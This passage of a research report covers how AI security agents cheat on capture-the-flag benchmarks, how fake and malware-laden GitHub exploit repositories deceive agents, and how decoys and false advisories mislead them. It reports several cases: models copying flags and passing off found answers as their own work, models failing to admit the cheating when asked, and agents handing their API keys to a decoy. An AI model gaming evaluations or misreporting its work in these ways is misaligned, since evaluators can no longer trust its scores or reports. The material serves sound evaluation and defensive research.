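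The objection is right about searching in general, but it does not excuse most of the cases in CTFusion. Looking something up is reasonable if the same information would exist in the situation that the test imitates. A guide to a common type of flaw meets this standard, but a page containing the flag does not, because the flag stands in for something like a customer database, which an attacker could not obtain by finding last year's solution to the same puzzle. Of the 71 cases, 63 involved a copied flag, so most fail even this generous standard.

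Write-ups are harder to classify because their role depends on what the test is meant to show. A write-up of the exact challenge gives away the answer if the test is about finding unknown flaws. If the test is about attacking a one-day vulnerability, detailed public instructions may well be available in real life, and using them is part of the task.

In its system card for the browsing agent deep research, OpenAI describes runs in which a model might find part of a write-up without looking for a solution. In other runs, a model might look for the solution but find write-ups of different challenges, which OpenAI does not count as contamination. Finding a flag online makes an agent's score equally inaccurate whether or not the agent was looking for it.

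Using a source is different from presenting its answer as one's own result. If the agent in the Tarnbrook example reads a write-up, runs the test it describes on the staging server and reports the output, the company learns something about its server. But if the agent cannot reach the server and reports the write-up's result as its own, the company will believe a test took place when none did. Claude Opus 4.8 did much the same in the Cybench challenge, although a flag checker provides no way to disclose that an answer came from the organisers' repository.

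Giving agents such a box might not be enough. When AISI asked models whether they had done anything suspicious, the models did not reliably mention their attempts to cheat, and described the behaviour as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules. Either way, evaluators who want to know where an answer came from have to read the log.

### What an inflated score does to a judgement of risk

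AI companies use CTF results to help decide how dangerous a model is and what safeguards it needs. If copying doubles a score, as it may have done in CTFusion, the model looks much better at breaking into new systems than it is. The company may then restrict it unnecessarily. A customer who buys the agent for defence may trust it to handle a new flaw that nobody has written about.

An inflated score can still show that a model falls below a risk threshold. In February 2025, OpenAI rated deep research as medium risk for cybersecurity. None of the models it tested reached the high-risk threshold, even when it included the attempts affected by browsing. Removing those attempts could only have lowered the scores, so OpenAI did not need to know exactly how much copying had helped. If an inflated score crosses the threshold, however, evaluators have to determine which challenges the model solved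 without copying.

In July 2025, OpenAI tested ChatGPT agent on more than 100 public hacking challenges. According to the ChatGPT agent system card, OpenAI focused on results without browsing to avoid solutions the model had looked up. This measures skill more cleanly, but it may understate the danger, since an attacker would leave the browser on. Evaluators need results both with and without browsing, and they need to check the logs of the browsing runs for copied answers.

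Copying can also distort comparisons between models. CAISI notes that a model that attempts a test as intended may score lower than one that searches for the answers. When Milner and colleagues gave credit only for demonstrated exploits, every model's score fell, by 17.4 to 22.6 percentage points, and the ranking of the models changed. (The paper uses "per cent", but only percentage points fit its counts.) Most of the drop came from exposed flags and from answers the models had worked out by reasoning, so very little of it involved the web.

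CTF scores have another weakness as a guide to how agents will handle web content. Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves*, warn that outside sources may return wrong or malicious material, and that researchers rarely test agents against it. A contest, unlike work outside one, has a checker that rejects wrong flags, and the agent can usually try again, so an agent that copies a wrong flag loses almost nothing.

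## Fake and malicious exploit code on GitHub

Anyone can upload a file to GitHub and call it an exploit, whereas a capture-the-flag contest has a checker that rejects wrong flags. An agent that searches GitHub for a proof of concept may find working code, an empty placeholder, code invented by a language model, or malware. Invented code has become common since 2025. Malware is much rarer, and two estimates of its share, both from the same university team, differ by a factor of four.

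### What a search returns

Most repositories that mention a CVE number concern that flaw. In a hand check of 200 of them, *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026) found only two with a mistyped number. But the study measures how much attention a flaw attracts, so it counts a repository as valid even if the code doesn't work or looks suspicious. Searching for "PoC" doesn't help much either. *Real-World Usability of Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts* (2025) notes that many websites mention a PoC without publishing one, while others publish one without using the term.

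Staff at VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities and exploits, check whether exploit code is real. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) reports that they had examined more than 17,800 PoCs and write-ups by mid-August 2026, about 40% more per day than in 2025. That total covers all of VulnCheck's sources, and GitHub supplies only 14–20% of the exploit code the company tracks in a year. The team has accepted about 45% of the GitHub repositories it reviewed in 2026, down from about 51% previously.

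The team's most common reason for rejecting a repository is that it contains no exploit. Some of these repositories are placeholders for code that will probably never arrive, and many are AI-written summaries of the flaw, full of emojis. The second most common reason is that the code is an AI-generated fake, which looks like an exploit but does not work. Peterson does not rank the other reasons, which are malicious code, links to sites that sell a supposed exploit, code scrambled to be unreadable, and copies of other people's repositories. Malicious repositories are a small share of the total, though the team sees them regularly.

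The 55% that VulnCheck rejects includes repositories that are not fake, such as copies of genuine exploits, which still work, and scripts that only check whether a system has the flaw. A defender's agent may find these scripts more useful than an exploit. VulnCheck also has a commercial interest in showing that unfiltered GitHub results are poor. The fall in the acceptance rate from 51% to 45% is probably better evidence than either figure alone because the same team reviewed the repositories throughout, although it may have become stricter after the first wave of AI-generated code in 2025.

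Peterson analyzes one of the more convincing fakes, which claims to exploit a 2026 flaw in libssh2, a library for encrypted connections. A real PoC had appeared the day after the flaw became public, and imitations followed. The fake's code waits for control of the target but does nothing to obtain it, and it omits a step that the real attack needs. Anyone who knows the flaw can see this quickly. However, an agent that compares the repository's description with the official advisory will find that they agree, because the description is a padded version of the advisory.

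Supposed exploits are most numerous just after a major vulnerability is announced. When React2Shell, a severe flaw in the React web software, became public in December 2025, VulnCheck's staff reviewed the supposed exploits by hand and the company called their number "staggering". Trend Micro, a security company, published an analysis of the proof-of-concept exploits, partly to correct misunderstandings that could have led organisations to set up defences that did not work.

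Real exploits often take longer to appear. *Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit* examined severe flaws that had a public PoC and that attackers were known to have exploited. The PoC typically came out 12 days after the flaw became public. If a company asks its agent about a new flaw on the first day, every PoC for it on GitHub may therefore be fake.

### What a fake does to a company's defences

A fake PoC can do damage even if its code is harmless. Security teams often write detection rules by running a public PoC against a vulnerable system and noting what the attack looks like in network traffic. If the PoC is wrong, the rule may look for the wrong thing. h0wdy and hrbrmstr imagine five AI-generated PoCs for the same flaw that all send their attack to the same wrong address within a piece of web software. A defender who sees that address in all five could reasonably conclude that real attacks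 use it, and write a rule that watches it. Real attackers use a different address, so the rule never catches them, and the company wrongly believes it is protected.

Two cases at GreyNoise in July 2025 came close to this. In the first, h0wdy had to write a rule for one of two Cisco flaws whose CVE numbers were hard to tell apart. On GitHub, h0wdy found PoCs that named the other flaw but differed from the original blog post in which part of the software they attacked and how. They might have been the missing exploit for the flaw that needed a rule, but h0wdy was suspicious and asked researchers at VulnCheck, who cleared up the confusion. Without their help, h0wdy could have lost a day to the mix-up.

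The next day, h0wdy came across an attempted attack on another Cisco product in GreyNoise's recorded traffic. One detail matched the real exploit, which the security firm Horizon3 had published, but the attack went to a different address. h0wdy reread Horizon3's post and found that address in a code sample mentioned only in passing. Someone, or more likely a language model, seemed to have picked it out and built an attack around it. Horizon3 confirmed that the attack could not work. The file it tried to upload would never reach the device, and its commands were in a language the receiving program could not interpret.

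Neither case led to a bad rule, so h0wdy and hrbrmstr have not documented the harm they warn about. The second case also complicates their warning, because somebody had sent the broken attack. A rule based on it would have caught real traffic and might have seemed successful, but it would have caught only attacks that were bound to fail.

Automation makes such mistakes easier to miss. *Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit* presents Encore, a tool that turns PoCs into rules for searching a company's logs, and Amazon's RuleForge does something similar with public descriptions of flaws. If a description is wrong and a synthetic test request repeats the error, the request will trigger the incorrect rule and appear to confirm it. Suspicion like h0wdy's that something looks "fishy" has to come from outside that test, such as from the engineer who makes the final decision.

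Fakes can also distort a company's priorities before anyone opens the code. Peterson warns that many commercial security products treat any GitHub PoC as a sign of increased risk without checking it. A company might then patch a flaw with ten fake exploits before one that attackers are already using. An agent that reads only "public exploit available" in such a product cannot tell that the exploit is an empty repository.

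### Code that attacks whoever runs it

In October 2025, the security company Kaspersky found the WebRAT campaign, which it describes in *From cheats to exploits* on its research site, Securelist. WebRAT is a trojan, malware disguised as something useful, and criminals first spread it as game cheats and pirated software. By September 2025, they were also putting it in GitHub repositories presented as exploits for newly publicised flaws. Kaspersky lists 15 such repositories.

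The repositories looked professional, with an explanation of the flaw, a list of affected systems, instructions for installing and using the exploit, and even advice on how to protect against it. The descriptions were so alike that Kaspersky strongly suspects a machine wrote them. Anyone who ran the download got a program that turned off Windows' built-in antivirus and installed WebRAT. The trojan lets its operators control the computer, steal from cryptocurrency wallets and messaging accounts, and record the screen, keyboard, webcam and microphone.

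Kaspersky thinks the criminals were targeting students and inexperienced security staff, because an experienced researcher would open an unknown exploit on an isolated machine and would recognise WebRAT, which had hardly changed since it was distributed as a game cheat. Kaspersky is inferring this from the quality of the bait, and its Securelist report gives no number of victims. An agent that runs PoCs on its owner's everyday laptop would be as exposed as the students, regardless of its security knowledge.

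Better evidence that people run such code comes from 2024. Datadog's *Getting a taste of your own medicine* (2024) traced 49 malicious repositories, many posing as PoCs, to a group the company calls MUT-1244. The group compromised hundreds of victims, including penetration testers, security researchers and other criminals, and stole private login keys and keys to cloud accounts. Some may have fallen for a separate phishing email instead, but Datadog confirmed that a number had downloaded and run code from the repositories. The group also obtained more than 390,000 usernames and passwords, apparently for WordPress sites. Other criminals had probably stolen these first, then exposed them to the group by checking them with one of its tools.

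Some of MUT-1244's repositories contained a genuine exploit that probably worked, with the malicious part buried in a supporting file of 45,000 lines. An agent that judges a PoC by its results would see the test succeed and correctly report that the server is vulnerable, without noticing that the attackers now have the login keys. VulnCheck found a similar case in which someone had copied its scanner for a 2023 flaw, added a few lines that downloaded and ran another program, and reposted it on GitHub. Peterson connects the download site with a campaign that wiped victims' disks.

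Reading the PoC does not always reveal the malware. In the ChocoPoC campaign, which the security companies YesWeHack and Sekoia uncovered in 2026, attackers put the malware in a separate package that the PoC installed before running. SC Media's *New ChocoPoC trojan targets security researchers with fake exploit code* (2026) reports at least seven such repositories, all for prominent flaws. The package had about 2,400 downloads, though some were probably by automated systems or researchers investigating it. ChocoPoC steals saved passwords and browser data. SC Media points out that ChocoPoC could spread further if a researcher added the infected code to a widely used security tool.

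Attackers also disguise malware as other security software. *Fake GitHub Security Tools Infect Over 2,000 PCs With Malware* (Paganini, 2026) reported a campaign in November whose fake tools disabled victims' defences and stole their data.

Stars, GitHub's equivalent of "likes", are a poor guide to which repositories are safe. Most PoCs have none, whether they are malicious or not, and MUT-1244's accounts starred each other's repositories. Feedly and Vulnmon, threat-intelligence services that collect news of possible attacks, automatically listed some of the group's repositories as PoCs for the flaws named in them. An agent that looked for a second source could therefore have found one that pointed back to the first.

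GitHub has taken down almost every malicious repository that VulnCheck reported, usually within a week. That can be too slow, because most people look for an exploit when a flaw is new, and an agent can find and run one on the first day.

### How many repositories are malicious

*How security professionals are being attacked* (El Yadmani, The and Gadyatskaya, 2022) reports at least one sign of malice in 4,893 of 47,313 PoC repositories, or 10.3%, which is the figure people usually quote. The researchers, from Leiden University, downloaded the repositories in April 2022, covering flaws with CVE numbers from 2017 to 2021. They searched the code automatically for signs such as internet addresses on public blacklists, Windows programs that antivirus services flagged for reasons unrelated to the flaw, and encoded text that concealed harmful instructions.

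The researchers expected some of the flagged repositories to be false alarms. For instance, a blacklisted address might appear only in a usage example, and the software could not tell how the code used it. Copies also inflated the count. All 41 repositories with one kind of hidden code traced to an experiment by the security researcher Curtis Brazzell, who had published harmless traps to see how many people would run a PoC without reading it. Because the method produces false alarms, it cannot establish a minimum, although the paper says at one point that "at least 10%" of the repositories contain malicious PoCs.

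*SecurePoC* (El Yadmani, The and Gadyatskaya, 2025) improves on the same team's earlier study. The team removed duplicates, which cut the original collection from 48,700 repositories to 9,392, then added newer ones for a total of 20,423. Automatic services still flagged just under 10%, but this time an experienced analyst examined a sample of 312 repositories that contained programs or web addresses. The services had flagged 101 of them, and the analyst confirmed malicious content in only 33. If the confirmed share of the sample (10.5%) holds for all 4,839 repositories of this kind, about 508 are malicious, or 2.5% of the whole collection.

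Sampling error alone means the true figure could be anywhere from about 1.8% to 3.4%. El Yadmani and colleagues describe 2.5% as a lower bound because it leaves out numerical internet addresses and encoded text, and because the analyst did not examine programs or web addresses that the services had cleared. They did check 100 repositories in which their tool had found nothing suspicious. None was malicious, but with a sample of 100 the true rate in this group could still be as high as 3%.

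The manual check in *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* used a very different method and also gave a figure of about 2.5%. GitHub had removed the owners' accounts for five of the 198 repositories with the right CVE number. The paper mentions malicious code only as a possible reason for the removals, so the match may well be a coincidence.

A low rate of malicious repositories matters more if an agent tries several. Suppose it runs five PoCs for the Tarnbrook flaw without checking them. If a share *p* of repositories is malicious and each choice is independent, the chance that all five are safe is (1 − *p*)⁵, so the chance of running at least one malicious repository is 1 − (1 − *p*)⁵. This is about 42% at the 2022 rate of 10.3%, and about 5% at a rate of 1%.

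| Share of repositories that are malicious | Chance of at least one in 5 tries | Chance of at least one in 100 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 10.3% (Leiden, 2022) | 42% | almost 100% |
| 2.5% (Leiden, 2025) | 12% | 92% |
| 1% (assumed) | 5% | 63% |

The last column is more relevant to agents. Few people would run 100 unfamiliar exploits in a week, but an agent working through a large company's list of open vulnerabilities could run that many in a day. At that volume, even the lowest rate in the table makes an infection more likely than not, unless the agent checks the code first or runs it in an isolated environment.

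None of these rates is a current measurement. The 10.3% describes repositories from 2022 and includes false alarms and copies. The 1% was not measured and is included for comparison. The 2.5% is the best estimate of the three, but its data stop in August 2024, before AI-generated fakes became common. Those fakes may have lowered the malicious share by adding thousands of harmless repositories, while the number of malicious ones stayed the same or grew.

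The independence assumption is also doubtful, because attackers concentrate on certain flaws. Kaspersky's 15 WebRAT repositories covered only ten flaws, and two of them had three repositories each. If every PoC were malicious for 10.3% of flaws and none were for the rest, an agent that tried five PoCs for one randomly chosen flaw would have a 10.3% chance of running malware, rather than 42%. Clustering lowers the risk for most searches but makes it much higher for the flaws that attackers choose. These tend to be new, severe and in the news, and they are also the ones a company is most likely to ask its agent about.

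Harmless fakes add to the danger because an agent that tries one may go on to run a malicious one. The calculation leaves this out. An agent can stop if the first exploit it tries works, but if the first three do nothing, it will probably try a fourth and a fifth.

### What is known about agents

The reported victims of these campaigns were people. Agents use the same material, as the attacker's agent that Unit 42 examined did, but nobody seems to have published measurements of how often agents run malicious PoCs or recognise and refuse them.

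The closest evidence comes from coding agents, which routinely download and run other people's software. *Fake GitHub Repo Tricks AI Agents Into Installing SolanaCry Malware* (Ahmed, October 2026) describes a repository that got such agents to install malware, which gave attackers remote access to developers' Windows computers. Attackers have already begun to target agents directly, though in this case with ordinary software rather than a proof-of-concept exploit.

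Mozilla's 0DIN security team had shown in June how this can happen even if the repository contains no obviously malicious code. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* reports that Anthropic's Claude Code followed normal-looking setup instructions, ran into an error and tried the suggested fix, which downloaded and ran code that gave an outsider control of the machine. Persistent agents are especially vulnerable because public exploits often fail at first due to a missing package or a wrong setting, and a good agent is expected to fix such problems by itself.

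In *Trojan Horse*, a larger laboratory study, Yang, Hou and colleagues (2026) built 384 poisoned repositories in nine programming languages and tried them on 12 models in four agent programs. Even commercial agents failed to protect themselves. However, the researchers' software used each detection to improve its disguises, so the test shows what a determined attacker could do. The results are weaker evidence about crude fakes like WebRAT, which an agent might well catch.

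It is hard to say whether agents would handle PoCs more or less safely than ordinary software. Code that opens a remote connection or tries to gain administrator rights is an obvious warning sign in a spreadsheet program, but it may be the purpose of an exploit. El Yadmani and colleagues note that antivirus software has the same problem and tends to flag honest and malicious PoCs alike. A security agent has to work out whom the code attacks, which is harder than detecting that it attacks someone. However, a security agent may be more suspicious of code than a coding agent is, and its operator is more likely to have put it in a sandbox.

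Agents also have some advantages over a hurried person, because they can decode disguised text in seconds and don't get bored. Peterson describes a malicious PoC for the web-hosting software cPanel that hid its instructions under several layers of simple encoding. This would deter many human readers, but a capable model could probably decode it before running anything. It is less clear that an agent would catch the malicious lines in the middle of the 45,000-line file from the MUT-1244 campaign. A model could read the whole file, but agents often read only part of a long file to save time and money.

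## What models do with false vulnerability information

Running a fake exploit often reveals that it is fake, but an agent may act on a false advisory or write-up without testing it unless it first doubts the text. Most experiments so far suggest that models are not skeptical enough and often proceed even after expressing suspicion. They do better when they can check a claim against something else, such as source code, and some newer models are harder to fool than older ones.

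### Invented CVE numbers

*Using LLMs for Security Advisory Investigations* (Abdullah, Nugroho and colleagues, 2025) tested ChatGPT on 100 real CVE numbers from GitHub's advisory database and 100 that a script had made up, after checking that none of the made-up numbers appeared in the NVD. For each number, ChatGPT filled in a form with a title, the affected product and version, the severity, the type of flaw, a publication date and a description. It wrote a plausible advisory for 96 of the real numbers and 97 of the made-up ones, so a plausible advisory was no evidence that the flaw existed.

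ChatGPT's answers were plausible but rarely accurate. When the researchers compared its advisories for 100 real CVE numbers with the originals, 95 were totally different and none came close to matching. ChatGPT did much better at the reverse task, naming the correct CVE number for 94 out of 100 real advisories when given their text. It had probably seen many of these flaws in training, but the number alone was not enough for it to produce the right description.

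The form may have encouraged ChatGPT to invent answers, because it allowed only the labelled fields and left no place to say that a number was unfamiliar. But the researchers also asked it directly whether the invented numbers were real or fake, and it flagged none of them. One person did all the grading. A second grader might have disagreed about which advisories were plausible, but probably not about most of the 95 mismatches.

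An agent with web access can look up a CVE number, which should expose most made-up ones. However, it may skip the search if it already seems to know the answer. An empty search result also does not prove that a number is fake, because issuers can reserve numbers before they publish the details.

Models also invent details other than CVE numbers, and newer models do it too. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026), a survey, reports that models given harmless code still find flaws in it, as if the request implied that there must be some. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested 17 models with questions about software components that do not exist. When a question named a made-up package from npm, the main collection of JavaScript packages, the models treated it as real 94% of the time, and the largest models did so 87% of the time. The test had only 12 such questions,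 but ten of them fooled at least 16 of the 17 models. Made-up Java interfaces fooled the largest models only 15% of the time. A false advisory that names a non-existent package might therefore fool a model that would catch other inventions.

### A real description of the wrong flaw

A search can also return accurate text about the wrong vulnerability. This happens easily when two flaws have similar names or are in products from the same vendor, as with the two Cisco flaws that h0wdy could not tell apart. Fayyazi, Zuzak and Yang (2025), in *LLM Embedding-based Attribution (LEA)*, recreated the problem with 500 severe vulnerabilities and three open models. They compared the answers a model gave without any added text to those it gave when supplied with the correct NVD entry, a general page about CVEs, or a description of another flaw.

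The study measured how much of an answer came from the added text. Inside a model, each token is represented by a vector, a long list of numbers. Let *v* be the vector for a token in the answer, and *v*₁, *v*₂ and so on be the vectors for tokens in the added text. If there are multipliers *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on such that *v* = *a*₁*v*₁ + *a*₂*v*₂ + …, then *v* contains nothing new, and the method can attribute the token to the added text. By this measure, 61% of the answer about one flaw from 2025 came from the added text, 13% from the question and 26% from the model's own knowledge.

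On the larger models, the method could distinguish between answers written with no text, general text and correct text more than 95% of the time. That figure does not cover answers written with wrong descriptions, which are a harder case. A model that faithfully uses a description of another flaw will correctly appear to have used its source well. The method can show an analyst that the agent relied on a page, but someone still has to check that the page is about the right flaw. Fayyazi and colleagues treat wrong retrieval as a limitation and warn against relying blindly on models for this work.

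### Seeing a decoy and attacking it anyway

Most evidence on how agents handle falsehoods during a task comes from defenders who plant them on purpose. *Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025) presents 15 techniques for hiding real systems from attacking agents, luring the agents to fake ones or trapping them in loops. Most of these techniques use no hidden instructions. The techniques protected all 11 practice machines on which the researchers tried them.

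The largest comparison of models with people is *Honeyquest for LLMs* (2026), by Prinos, Brush and Denton of Horizon3, the security firm that published the real exploit in h0wdy's second case. It reuses a questionnaire for human hackers from *Honeyquest* (2024). After a short tutorial, the human participants marked individual lines in snapshots of computer systems, such as file lists or web server logs. Some snapshots contained a real weakness, some a decoy and some neither. The Horizon3 team gave 174 snapshots to 21 models and asked them to mark the lines worth attacking and the lines that looked like traps. Each model judged each snapshot three times, and the team compared the resulting 10,962 decisions with those of 47 people.

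*Hacking the Hackers* (2026), Horizon3's summary of the study, reports that the models marked decoys as weaknesses 78.5% of the time, compared with 37% for people. The models also identified 77.6% of the real weaknesses, compared with 44% for people. The models thus marked decoys about as often as real weaknesses, and people were only slightly better at telling the two apart. Much of the difference between models and people may therefore come from the models' tendency to mark more lines overall.

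The study's best-known finding is that models often attack even after noticing a possible trap, which the researchers call the recognition–action gap. When a model's reasoning mentioned a possible trap, the model still attacked 73.4% of the time and avoided the trap 20% of the time. Models that mentioned traps more often were no better at avoiding them. Claude Opus 4.8 recognised a trap in 98% of its reasoning and fell for 73% of the traps, while Llama 4 Maverick recognised one in 10% and fell for 68%.

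Only some of this gap is a failure to act on good judgement. In one of the company's examples, Kimi K2.5 correctly dismissed two lines as bait but mistook a third planted line for a real one and attacked it. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 called an absurdly old version number "possibly a honeypot banner, but worth probing". Marking a line on a questionnaire has no penalty, so trying a doubtful one is reasonable if it might be real. An attacker who can make thousands of attempts might think the same way.

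Horizon3 concludes that smarter models are no better at resisting traps, but its own figures for successive models suggest that they may be improving. Claude Opus 4.6 fell for 92% of the traps, Opus 4.7 for 77% and Opus 4.8 for 73%. The rate for OpenAI's models dropped from 82% with GPT-5.4 to 72% with GPT-5.5. Even the newest models fell for the traps about twice as often as the people did.

hrbrmstr (2026), in *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers*, points out that each model answered in a single turn, without tools or memory. A real agent could open a suspicious file or try a password and learn from the result. The questionnaire shows how a model judges evidence at first sight, which is also how an agent may treat an advisory that it reads once and never checks.

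### A successful attack on the wrong copy

*A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) tested decoys on agents with tools. The agents attacked disposable copies of real web applications, including the 40 from CVE-Bench, and were given no description of the flaws.

Before an attack, one Claude Opus 4.8 agent reads the application's source code and predicts up to ten places where an attacker might strike. A second agent designs decoys for that application, such as fake pages and passwords. Planning takes 7 to 16 minutes and costs about $2 per application. During the attack, a router, a fixed program with no model in it, monitors each visitor. If a visitor opens a decoy, uses a fake password or attacks one of the predicted places, the router classes it as an attacker. From then on, without notifying the attacker, the router sends all its requests to a shadow copy, an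 isolated duplicate of the site that holds a fake secret.

| Attacker and tasks | Real site compromised without decoys | Real site compromised with decoys | Attack worked only on the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, CVE-Bench | 26 of 40 | 5 of 40 | Not recorded |
| ARTEX, CVE-Bench | 20 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 14 of 40 |
| ARTEX, new tasks | 15 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 12 of 20 |

ARTEX, the tool that attackers began using in 2026, ran on the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Its exploits often worked, but only on the copy. Nine of its 40 CVE-Bench runs with decoys were missing or invalid, mostly because the agent had used a forbidden web tool. None of the runs that took place compromised the real site. The researchers developed the decoys using observations of Claude Opus 4.8 on CVE-Bench, so the 20 new tasks are a fairer test of the design.

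These results are stronger evidence about how to protect a website than about what the agents believed. In 28 of the 51 valid ARTEX runs behind the table, the router identified the attacker because the attacker targeted a place that the planning agent had predicted, which an agent could do without believing anything false. In the other 23, ARTEX opened a decoy or sent a request to a fake address. Roh and colleagues have no such breakdown for Claude Opus 4.8, so it is unknown how many of the 21 attacks the defence prevented depended on fooling the model. They also did not test whether simply blocking each attacker would have worked as well.

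ARTEX's final reports are better evidence of what it accepted as real. The researchers ran it on 120 tasks with decoys. Half used an extended version of the defence, in which a model plants more decoys during the attack. ARTEX reported a planted secret as a genuine discovery in 30 of the 120 tasks. In 20 of those 30, it had no working exploit, so the planted secret was its only apparent success. Someone using ARTEX to test a site would have received a false report of a serious leak.

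Five of the 30 reports correctly labelled another item as a decoy. In one, ARTEX found a leaked administrator password and decided it was a decoy because the login failed. It then reported that a secret key from the same file was real. A careful human tester would probably have distrusted the whole file. In seven other runs, ARTEX recorded a planted secret but questioned it. Its doubts came from checking whether the site behaved consistently. For example, it stopped trusting one page that returned the same secret whatever ARTEX requested.

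Claude Opus 4.8 submitted no planted secrets in 80 runs with decoys. It may be a better model, but its instructions were also more specific. Both attackers were told to be sceptical of convenient shortcuts, and the instructions for Opus gave leaked credentials and backup files as examples. The researchers also collected the secrets differently. Opus had to choose a value and write it to a file. For ARTEX, a program took the first suitable value from its findings, report or command output, and the researchers then checked whether ARTEX had presented it as real.

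### When agents avoid or ignore the bait

Two other recent tests with live decoys had very different results. *AgentSnare* (2026) builds a fake environment around the agent as it explores. Four attacking models made three attempts at each of 15 real web applications and failed to exploit any of them. *AgentTrap* (Wang, Yu and Sun, 2026) tested eight agents, each with two models, on an application with one real flaw and one decoy that adapted its replies to the agent's behaviour. The agents still exploited the real flaw in 38 of 48 runs, down from 46 without the decoy. That flaw seems to have been easy to find, so most agents had little reason to rely on the decoy.

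AgentTrap's decoy also tried to get each agent to hand over its API key, the credential it uses to access its model. Two agents, both running DeepSeek models, handed it over in a total of nine runs. One had standing instructions to inspect responses for malicious content, but it apparently mistook the request for a normal step in the attack. Three agents running Claude models recognised the attempted theft and refused. Another agent could not have complied, because its tools ran in a sandbox without access to the key.

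In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) ran a small model against a test service that leaked a genuine key. In two runs with decoys nearby, the agent ignored every decoy, took the real key and copied the protected records in six requests. Ghifiardi then put a fake key where the real one had been, and a still smaller model used it in 19 of 20 runs. Decoys therefore seem to work best where the agent has to look anyway, which for an agent researching a new flaw is the top of the search results.

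The fake key stopped all 20 thefts of the records, but so did removing the leak. In a separate trial, an agent with a legitimate task had the correct key in its instructions, but chose the fake one it found and lost its access. This is only one case, but it shows that an agent may trust information it finds over what its own operator has told it.

Warnings can help, and *Rouxii* (2026) found that suitable prompting makes agents much better at recognising decoys. It is less clear that they then make better decisions. hrbrmstr notes that Honeyquest for LLMs, in which models attacked traps they had just named, conflicts with an earlier test by Tracebit, a company that sells decoys. In Tracebit's test, simply telling agents that there might be decoys sharply reduced their successful attacks, including those by Claude Opus 4.7. A warned agent might do worse because it avoids real targets as well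 as fake ones, which is a problem for a company using the agent to find its own weaknesses.

A warning is also of limited use if the agent lacks the time or money to check its suspicions. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify*, studied 300 runs in which a small model searched open-source projects for flaws. Checking a suspected flaw took 11 times as long as thinking of one, and the agent gave up on 63% of the checks it started. The researchers then added safe code that looked vulnerable to 33 projects. Five models, working within the same limits on time and money, found between 38.7% and 60.4% fewer real flaws. An agent warned of possible decoys still found 37.2% fewer than an agent given the same warning but no decoys.

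Zhang and colleagues designed these decoys to be nearly impossible to rule out. In one type, the dangerous code runs only if the program receives a number *x* for which *x*² leaves the remainder *A* when divided by *N*, and they choose *A* and *N* so that no such *x* exists. For example, if *A* = 2 and *N* = 15, trying the numbers from 0 to 14 shows that no square leaves a remainder of 2. With an *N* hundreds of digits long, nobody could try every case. The defender made *N* by multiplying two large primes and can use them to confirm quickly that the code is safe, but there is no known fast method for anyone who lacks the primes. Few false advisories will be this hard to refute, but an agent with many flaws to investigate may still skip a check that takes minutes.

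### How far this applies to false advisories

A decoy and a false advisory both work only if the agent treats planted or mistaken text as evidence. But an attacker loses little by trying a suspicious password, so its agent may use a planted one without really believing it is genuine. A company's agent that accepts a false advisory may shut down a healthy server, so its operator has good reason to make it more cautious. A false advisory should also be easier to expose than a good decoy, because the decoy responds consistently to the agent's actions, while the advisory is fixed text about software that the agent can often inspect.

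False reassurance may be worse than anything in the decoy studies. When an agent acts on a decoy, the result may reveal the trick, as the failed login did for ARTEX. But a write-up that wrongly calls a flaw harmless gives the agent a reason to stop before it sees the evidence that would correct the mistake. Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (2026) tested something similar in an Amazon cloud environment, using a fake security report that described real targets as decoys. Across four of the seven models, runs that achieved at least one of the attacker's goals fell from 39 of 40 to 2 of 40. Some agents believed the report and stopped early.

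Tracebit has an interest in showing that deception works, and these four models were easier to fool than the other three. When Tracebit used all nine of its techniques together, the four never reached a goal, but OpenAI's Astra still did in eight runs out of ten. Tracebit itself says that more capable models are harder to deceive.

Defenders' agents have also acted on false reports. *Adversarial Bug Reports as a Security Risk* (2025) gave 51 misleading bug reports to a code-repair agent. Of these, 46 had the intended harmful effect, though in 13 of those cases the only harm was wasted effort. Fourteen of the reports aimed to make the agent undo the fix for a known vulnerability, and 13 succeeded. *Adversarial Testing of Automated Program Repair Agents for Security Vulnerabilities* (Trad, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 750 misleading reports. In 51.7% of cases on average, the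 agents repaired the code successfully but also added harmful behaviour. A model that screened the reports beforehand judged only 62.3% correctly.

These agents had access to the code, so access to the evidence does not guarantee that an agent will use it properly. But someone wrote the reports to prompt a particular change, so they resemble instructions more than an advisory with a wrong version number does.

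*Poisoned Playbooks* (Park, Choi and Nam, 2026) is the most direct test of how agents respond to false write-ups. The researchers wrote accounts of hacking challenges and real vulnerabilities, put a false central claim in each account, and gave them to agents that normally consult a library of 8,651 security write-ups. They counted a claim as adopted if the agent's plan depended on it. Some agents dismissed a real flaw, some pursued an attack route that did not exist, and others chose the right flaw but a method that could not work.

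Claude Opus 4.6 rejected the false claims about three famous vulnerabilities, including Log4Shell, a 2021 flaw in widely used logging software. It accepted the false claims about seven of the eight flaws that became public after its training data ended, including React2Shell. An earlier Claude model had accepted the claim about the eighth, a flaw in the database Redis, but Opus 4.6 knew enough about Redis to reject it. Severity does not explain why Opus 4.6 rejected some claims and accepted others, since nearly all 11 flaws had severity scores close to the maximum.

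Park and colleagues explain the results by asking what the agent could have used to refute each claim.

| Evidence against the false claim | What the agents did |
|---|---|
| Source code or settings that the agent can read | Almost always rejected the claim |
| General knowledge that a model may have from training | Newer models rejected some claims that older ones accepted |
| How the software behaves when it runs, which the agent has not observed | Accepted the claim, whichever model was in use |

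If a write-up says that a default setting makes the Tarnbrook flaw harmless, the agent can check the settings file on the staging server to see whether the setting is on. If the write-up says that the operating system blocks the attack, the files may not show whether this is true, and the agent has to test the server. None of the agents in the study tried to check such a claim, for example by finding the exact software version or probing the running system.

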